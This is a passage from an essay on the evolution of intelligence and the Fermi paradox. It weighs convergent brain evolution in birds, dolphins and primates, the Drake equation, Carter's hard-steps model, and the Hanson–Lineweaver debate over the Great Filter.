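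Specialists also interpret the results differently. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, thinks Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the findings fit Karten's ideas better. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes the cell populations beneath these different forebrains as deeply conserved, and the rival models of their evolution as unresolved. The experiments also used chickens, not crows or parrots. They support a separate origin for circuits that advanced cognition uses, but do not directly show that intelligence evolved twice.

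Tosches told Quanta that there are few ways to build an intelligent brain, "at least within vertebrates". That could mean that few designs work at all, as Conway Morris believes, or that vertebrates inherited few options, as Lineweaver believes. Comparing birds with mammals can't show which explanation is right, because both are vertebrates. Comparing them with octopuses might, but biologists know much less about how octopus brains work.

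### Large brains without technology

Evolving a large brain independently is not enough for a species to build radio telescopes. Lineweaver's best example is the dolphin. Dolphins and their close relatives had evolved large brains by about 20 million years ago and have developed no such technology since.

His figures exaggerate the case. He gives dolphins and humans the same EQ, about 8. Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, puts humans at 6 to 7 and the most encephalized dolphins at 4 to 5, and Mussini also gives 4 to 5 for dolphins. So dolphins have never had human-sized brains relative to their bodies, let alone for 20 million years. Mussini adds that in some branches of the dolphin group relative brain size grew faster over the last 10 million years than it did in human ancestors, so those animals did not have their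 present relative brain size 20 million years ago.

The dolphin's lack of hands may matter less than Lineweaver suggests. New Caledonian crows make hooked probes from twigs with their beaks, and Goffin's cockatoos make a set of different tools and use them in sequence. In New Zealand, one of the isolated lands Lineweaver discusses, the kea, a parrot, uses sticks to set off baited traps. This counts against the view that nothing there moved towards human-like intelligence, although Mussini traces the abilities of parrots to an ancestor that lived before the kea's lineage separated from the rest.

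These animals lack open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the improvements of the last and adds its own. Technology such as the radio telescope depends on this kind of culture, because no individual could invent it from nothing. The crows' tools vary between regions in ways that hint at gradual improvement, but only humans have kept building on earlier improvements without an apparent limit.

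Mussini doubts that this last step was a serious obstacle. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated less than 10 million years ago, and the behaviour that distinguishes modern humans from their common ancestor with Neanderthals took only tens or hundreds of thousands of years to appear. Earlier transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, were hundreds of millions or billions of years apart. The first steps may also have been small. Monkeys that pound stones produce sharp flakes almost indistinguishable from some early cutting tools, so human ancestors may have begun by using flakes they were already making by accident. Conway Morris draws the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, because other primates smash stones and never realize that the flakes could be useful.

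The human transition happened quickly once it had begun, but its speed is only weak evidence of how often such transitions begin. The other lineages on Mussini's list give a rough indication. By his dates, parrots have had something like their present abilities for about 30 million years, New World monkeys for 20 million, Old World monkeys for 17 million, dolphins and crows for perhaps 15 million each, and elephants for 8 million. Excluding octopuses, whose dates are too uncertain, these lineages total about 105 million years without open-ended cumulative culture. The total must also exclude humans, because nobody would be asking the question if the human transition had not happened.

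If each lineage has a constant chance λ of making the transition per million years, the probability that none does so in T million years is

e^(−λT)

If T is 105, the probability of this outcome is about 0.5% for an average wait of 20 million years, 35% for 100 million years, and 90% for 1,000 million years. The calculation treats each group as a single lineage and some of the dates are guesses, but it is evidence against a quick and easy transition. It cannot distinguish a moderately slow transition from one so rare that it would never happen on most planets with crows and dolphins.

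## What follows for the number of civilizations and the Great Filter?

Astronomers know the number of Earth-like planets in the galaxy to within a factor of roughly a hundred. But *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reports that estimates of f_i in the literature span 100 orders of magnitude. Any estimate of the number of civilizations therefore depends mostly on what its author believes about evolution.

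A recent calculation makes this easy to see. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, compress the Drake equation into

N = N_EH · f · L / L_s

Here N_EH is the number of habitable Earth-like planets, which Rahvar and Rouhani take to be a million, f is the product of f_l, f_i and f_c, and L_s is how long a planet can support life, about 5 billion years. They set f to 1, which assumes that every such planet eventually produces a technological civilization. N is then L divided by 5,000. If civilizations typically lasted longer than 5,000 years, the galaxy should contain more than one at a time. Nobody has found a second, so they take 5,000 years as an upper limit on the typical lifespan.

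For other values of f, the limit is 5,000/f years, which is 50,000 years if f is 0.1 and 5 million years if f is 0.001. The limit has no effect if f is one in a million, because it is then 5 billion years, the whole period for which the planet can support life.

Even with f at 1, the limit is loose. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, which puts the limit anywhere from 50,000 years down to 500. If the expected number of other civilizations is one, there is still a 37% chance that none exist. Lowering that chance to 5% requires an expected number of three, which raises the limit to 15,000 years. Rahvar and Rouhani also concede that two civilizations could coexist without noticing each other unless they lasted around 100,000 years.

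They set f to 1 because they think evolution tends to increase complexity, which makes intelligent beings "a certainty and just a matter of time". This is essentially the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, though they don't name it. Anyone who rejects that hypothesis, as Lineweaver does, can learn nothing from the calculation about how long civilizations last.

### Two explanations for the silence

Lineweaver puts the chance of life on an Earth-like planet at about 10%, because life arose quickly on Earth. A million such planets would then include about 100,000 with life. He gives no figure for f_i, but he expects none of those 100,000 planets to have a radio telescope.

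Conway Morris also thinks we are alone, but he can't explain it in the same way. The Week's *Human-like aliens 'almost certainly' exist, says evolutionary biologist* quotes his view that intelligent life will emerge in any habitable zone that "doesn't boil or freeze". If so, f_i is close to 1 and some other factor must be small. In his 2003 book *Life's Solution*, subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, he sided with those who think planets fit for complex life are rare. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying that not every Earth-like planet will have life, which would make f_l the small factor.

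Suppose that civilizations last a million years and that nearly every planet with life produces one. For the expected number of civilizations to be no more than one, at most one Earth-like planet in 200 can have life. Lineweaver's figure is one in ten. Astronomers could eventually distinguish between these rates by using telescopes to look for chemical traces of life in the atmospheres of other planets. Finding widespread life but still no sign of other civilizations would fit Lineweaver's view and would be hard to reconcile with Conway Morris's, unless civilizations are short-lived.

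Conway Morris has since made his position harder to defend. He now accepts that the galaxy has an enormous number of Earth-like planets, many of them billions of years older than ours. He estimates that a civilization could colonize the galaxy in about 100 million years, so visitors should have reached the Earth by the Cambrian. He doubts that every civilization destroyed itself or lost interest in travel. This leaves him no small factor in the Drake equation to explain the visitors' absence. He suggests instead that the universe may not be purely material, and cites sightings of unidentified aerial phenomena by US Navy pilots as a possible hint. A simpler conclusion from the same premises is that one of the factors he considers large is small, and f_i is an obvious candidate.

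The two men's extreme views of f_i are not very surprising. David Kipping and Lewis argue, according to Centauri Dreams, that fractions of this kind are probably close to 0 or 1. Someone who repeatedly tests whether an unknown compound dissolves expects it to do so nearly always or nearly never, and would find a result near one half contrived. But planets differ from one another more than repeated trials of one compound do, so an intermediate f_i remains possible.

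### What our own existence can tell us

Sagan's best reply to Mayr was that, counted by planets, intelligence has one success in one trial. But only planets that have observers can enter this count. Whether intelligence evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a trillion, every observer finds that it evolved on their own planet. The observation has a probability of 1 in both cases, so it is not evidence for one over the other.

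Our existence rules out values of f_i so small that there would probably be no observers anywhere. But if 10^24 planets had life, intelligence would almost certainly evolve on at least one of them whether f_i was 0.5 or 10^−20, so a vast range remains possible.

*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) reports an objection to this reasoning by Whitmire, who discusses the origin of life. Whitmire argues that we should judge the evidence as if we did not yet know that the Earth had life. Life on Earth would then be more probable if life arises easily, so its existence would be evidence that life does arise easily. This would be right if somebody had picked out the Earth beforehand, but we are studying it because we evolved here.

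The same selection effect weakens the case for Lineweaver's 10% figure. As *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) explains, if some steps towards observers are very slow, observers will exist only on planets where those steps happened early enough. Life's early start on Earth may therefore be weak evidence of how easily life begins.

Other lineages provide better evidence than our own, as Mussini points out, because we would exist whether or not crows and octopuses had become intelligent. For the same reason, the animals of New Zealand and Madagascar are more informative about f_i than human ancestors are. The many lineages Mayr cites that did not evolve human-like intelligence are therefore evidence in a way that Sagan's one success, humans, is not, although they all come from one planet.

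### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the date of our arrival that the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence is much longer than the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. If the two times were about equal, that would be an odd coincidence, since Carter thought they depend on unrelated processes. If he is right, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do usually produce it late, as the Earth did.

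Suppose that intelligence requires n hard steps in a fixed order, with low constant rates λ_1 to λ_n. The probability that all of them have happened by time t is about

λ_1 λ_2 … λ_n t^n / n!

The chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t^n, so most successes come near the end of the habitable period T, with an average of T/(n + 1) left over. The Earth has perhaps 1 billion habitable years left out of 5 billion, which suggests about four hard steps.

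Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of four transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence) to estimate how long each should take on average. Before taking the dates into account, they treated every order of magnitude for these times as equally likely. They concluded that the average times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

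The claim that the expected times exceed the Earth's lifetime by "many orders of magnitude" is the weaker part of this result. The dates are strong evidence against transitions that usually take a few thousand years, but they cannot rule out extremely slow ones. As the expected times grow without limit, the probability density of the observed dates, given that observers exist, approaches n!/T^n rather than zero. So how far the estimates extend above the Earth's lifetime depends on the largest values the team allowed at the start, and they admit that any choice of these is controversial. An analysis by Kipping that used only life's early start and our late arrival was less decisive. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on Intelligent Life in the Universe* (2020), it favoured common life but left open how common intelligence is.

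In his review of the four-transition study, Lineweaver explained its method with an analogy. A researcher gives a crow a set of puzzles of unknown difficulty and 50 minutes to solve them. Puzzles it solves quickly are probably easy. Life on Earth is 40 minutes into such a session. It solved the first puzzle, its own origin, near the start, but human-like intelligence evolved only about a second ago, so that puzzle looks hard.

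But results from crows on Earth apply to other planets only if those planets have crows. Lineweaver objects that complex cells, sex and human-like intelligence arose in our own lineage and in no other major lineage on Earth. He says that applying their dates to other planets is like using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same change will happen elsewhere. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their conclusion assumes intelligent life elsewhere needs analogous transitions. If it can evolve by other routes, as Sagan thought, slow steps on our route do not show that it is rare.

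Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps even on Earth. Carter could think of no reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, but they suggest that there was too little oxygen. People cannot live permanently in air with less than about 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history, which may be why we arrived late.

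They also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Other lineages may have taken them and died out, or the first to succeed may have prevented others from following. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned free-living cyanobacteria into permanent photosynthetic organelles only once, in the ancestors of algae and plants. Then they recognized that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done something very similar within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we wouldn't know they had existed.

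The case is less persuasive for human intelligence. Mills and colleagues observe that other animals use tools and solve problems, and that modern humans may have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. But Neanderthals inherited nearly all the traits that matter for human-like intelligence from an ancestor they shared with us, so they would hardly count as a second origin of it.

The oxygen explanation also doesn't remove Carter's coincidence, because it doesn't explain why oxygen took so much of the Earth's habitable period to build up. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) defends Carter's premise that unrelated timescales rarely match. Its example is that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period. But half-lives vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, and the timescales of slow planetary processes probably vary much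 less, so a match between two of those would be less surprising. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that the rise of oxygen could itself be unlikely, in which case the hard steps would be geological. They present their model as an alternative to Carter's, not a refutation. Their model predicts that signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Lineweaver would expect none.

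### Is the barrier behind us?

Robin Hanson used the term Great Filter for whatever makes it very unlikely that lifeless matter leads to a civilization visible across space. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) lists his nine steps: a suitable star system, reproductive molecules such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, intelligent, tool-using animals, a civilization like ours, and an explosion of colonization. If no civilization has completed the ninth step, at least one of the nine must be very improbable.

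It matters to us whether the main barrier to becoming a visible civilization lies behind us or ahead. Let f be the chance that an Earth-like planet produces a civilization like ours, and q the chance that such a civilization goes on to become visible across the galaxy. If none has done so from a million Earth-like planets, f · q is probably below 3 in a million, since a higher value would predict more than three visible civilizations. If f is 1, then q is probably below 3 in a million, and something stops nearly every civilization at our stage, whether extinction or a choice to stay at home. If f is one in a million, q could have any value. Fossils on Mars would therefore be bad news, because they would suggest that the early steps are easy and make it more likely that the barrier lies ahead. A tiny f_i, the chance that life evolves human-like intelligence, would be reassuring because it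 would make it more likely that the barrier is behind us.

Mills and colleagues note that most SETI researchers don't find the silence puzzling, because they have searched so little of the sky. That is a good reason not to infer much from the lack of radio signals, but it is a weaker reason to discount the absence of a civilization that has settled nearly every star system.

Hanson does not think that much of the filter lies in the evolution of intelligence. In his 2010 Overcoming Bias post *Brain Size Is Not A Filter*, he argued that the largest brains had kept growing for half a billion years and that human-level intelligence followed soon after brains reached human size. He thought large brains were likely given time and social life, and that social life was likely too. But the study he was commenting on, by Shultz and Dunbar, found no general growth of brains across mammals. The size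 of the largest brain to have evolved so far can also rise without any selection for intelligence.

His point about speed is stronger, and Carter's model can test it. In that model, the chance that the wait for a given hard step is shorter than t is

1 − (1 − t/T)^n

If there were four hard steps in 5 billion years, the probability that a given step took 3 million years or less is only 0.24%. Human brains grew over roughly that period, so if the wait for human-like intelligence began when the growth did, the step does not look hard. If the wait began with the first brains, some 500 million years ago, the probability of a wait that short is 34%, which is no evidence against a hard step. Parrots may have had their present abilities for 30 million years, which suggests that the wait began well before human brains started to grow. That puts the probability above 2%, which is still low enough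 to give Hanson's view some support.

### Hanson and Lineweaver in 2022

Hanson answered Lineweaver's review in a letter to Inference (2022). He offered two ways to draw conclusions about other planets from the Earth's example without assuming that they repeat our history.

R is the chance that a planet produces life at our level, with nuclear power and spaceflight, while it stays habitable. If R varies between planets, observers are more likely to find themselves where it is high. Hanson supposes that R is lognormally distributed, so its logarithm follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The median R is then e^μ for planets but higher, at e^(μ + σ²), for observers. The chance that the Earth's R differs from the observers' median by more than a factor of e^(3.09σ) is only one in 500.

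If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, the observers' median is about 200 times the ordinary one. Such a gap makes other planets less promising than the Earth, which strengthens the case for rarity. Hanson's inequality also implies, for any σ, that the average R across planets is at most about 120 times the Earth's. So if the Earth's chance was one in a billion, the average is no better than about one in 8 million. The Earth's chance is hard to know, and an estimate has to come from something like the four-transition study.

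Hanson's other route uses the empty sky. If P is the average chance that a star has a planet that reached our level by 10 million years ago, and Q is the chance that such a planet produces a permanently visible civilization within the next 10 million years, the expected number of visible civilizations in the galaxy is

E = 2 × 10^11 · P · Q

He takes Q to be at least one in a million and E to be below 1,000. This gives P < 10^3 / (2 × 10^11 × 10^−6) = 5 × 10^−3, or fewer than one star in 200.

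That limit is weak, because one star in 200 is still a billion planets at our level. Hanson's limit of 1,000 for E is higher than it needs to be. Seeing no visible civilizations is good evidence that E is below about 3, which lowers the limit on P to 1.5 × 10^−5. Even so, 3 million planets could have reached our level. In general the number is below 3/Q, so the argument doesn't show that civilizations like ours are rare unless we have a fair chance of becoming visible ourselves.

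Lineweaver did not dispute the arithmetic, but replied that "advanced life" is a group with one known member. He argued that a group general enough to include extraterrestrials should also include our closest relatives here on Earth, such as chimpanzees, gorillas and frogs. Since Hanson excludes them, his group is a single species. Lineweaver then rewrote Hanson's paragraph with "species" in place of "planet". In that version, humans have an R of 1 and every other species has an R of 0, which gives us no basis for conclusions about anyone else.

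The premise about relatives holds only for groups defined by descent, not for groups defined by what their members do. Bats and birds are both flying animals, but bats are more closely related to whales, which do not fly. A functional group can also be real even if it has only one known member for a long time. Insects were the only flying animals for perhaps 100 million years before pterosaurs evolved, and during that time flight could have seemed peculiar to insects. *Paulinella* added a second member to a group that biologists thought had only one.

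The rewritten paragraph also wrongly treats outcomes as chances, as if a lottery winner had a probability of 1 of winning and the losers had a probability of 0. The failure of other species to build radio telescopes is evidence that R is low, but it doesn't make R zero. Lineweaver also counts Hanson among those who believe in a strong selection pressure towards human-like intelligence. But Hanson's model requires only some chance per unit of time, not a strong selection pressure, and he argues in his letter that life at our level is rare.

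The part of the reply that still holds is that defining a group does not show that it has any members. Earth has no second case to show that this group has other members, and Hanson's equations do not show it either.

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who defends SETI, found a similar shift from function to ancestry in Simpson's 1964 paper. Simpson defined a humanoid as any organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy, but then calculated the odds against "duplicating man". In his 2014 re-analysis, Ćirković pictures all possible body plans as a space. Few dispute that humans occupy a tiny region of it. Simpson's conclusion also requires that intelligent, communicating species occupy no more than that region, and he gave no argument for this. Ćirković regards the size of the region such species could occupy as a question for research.

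He also borrows another explanation for the silence from Stanislaw Lem's novel *Fiasco*. Civilizations may pass quickly through the stage at which we could recognize them and then become something we cannot detect. The sky would then be quiet even if f_i were large.

### A filter without a ladder

If Lineweaver is right that f_i is very small, most of the barrier is behind us, and our failure to detect other civilizations is no reason to fear for our future. But he would not describe the barrier as a filter on the way to our level, because he rejects the idea that species can be ranked by level. He asks whether sparrows are at a higher level than frogs, or dogs than red oaks. If these questions make no sense, neither does putting humans at the top of a scale or treating frogs as having failed to become human.

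Some models do depend on such a scale. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) moves each planet through four stages (no life, primitive life, intelligent life and the space age) and assumes that life never skips one. Some supporters of SETI share Lineweaver's complaint. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) accuses Carter's followers of "chain-of-being anthropocentrism". Mills and colleagues point out that Carter himself rejected the idea of evolution as progress towards humans.

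The Great Filter argument does not depend on the evolutionary ladder. Hanson's nine steps describe one route, but P and Q are the chances that a planet reaches two outcomes by any route. Lineweaver's objection therefore counts against estimates that multiply the difficulties of our own past steps, but it does not affect E = 2 × 10^11 · P · Q. In those terms, he thinks P is close to zero. If so, we can infer nothing about Q from the empty sky.
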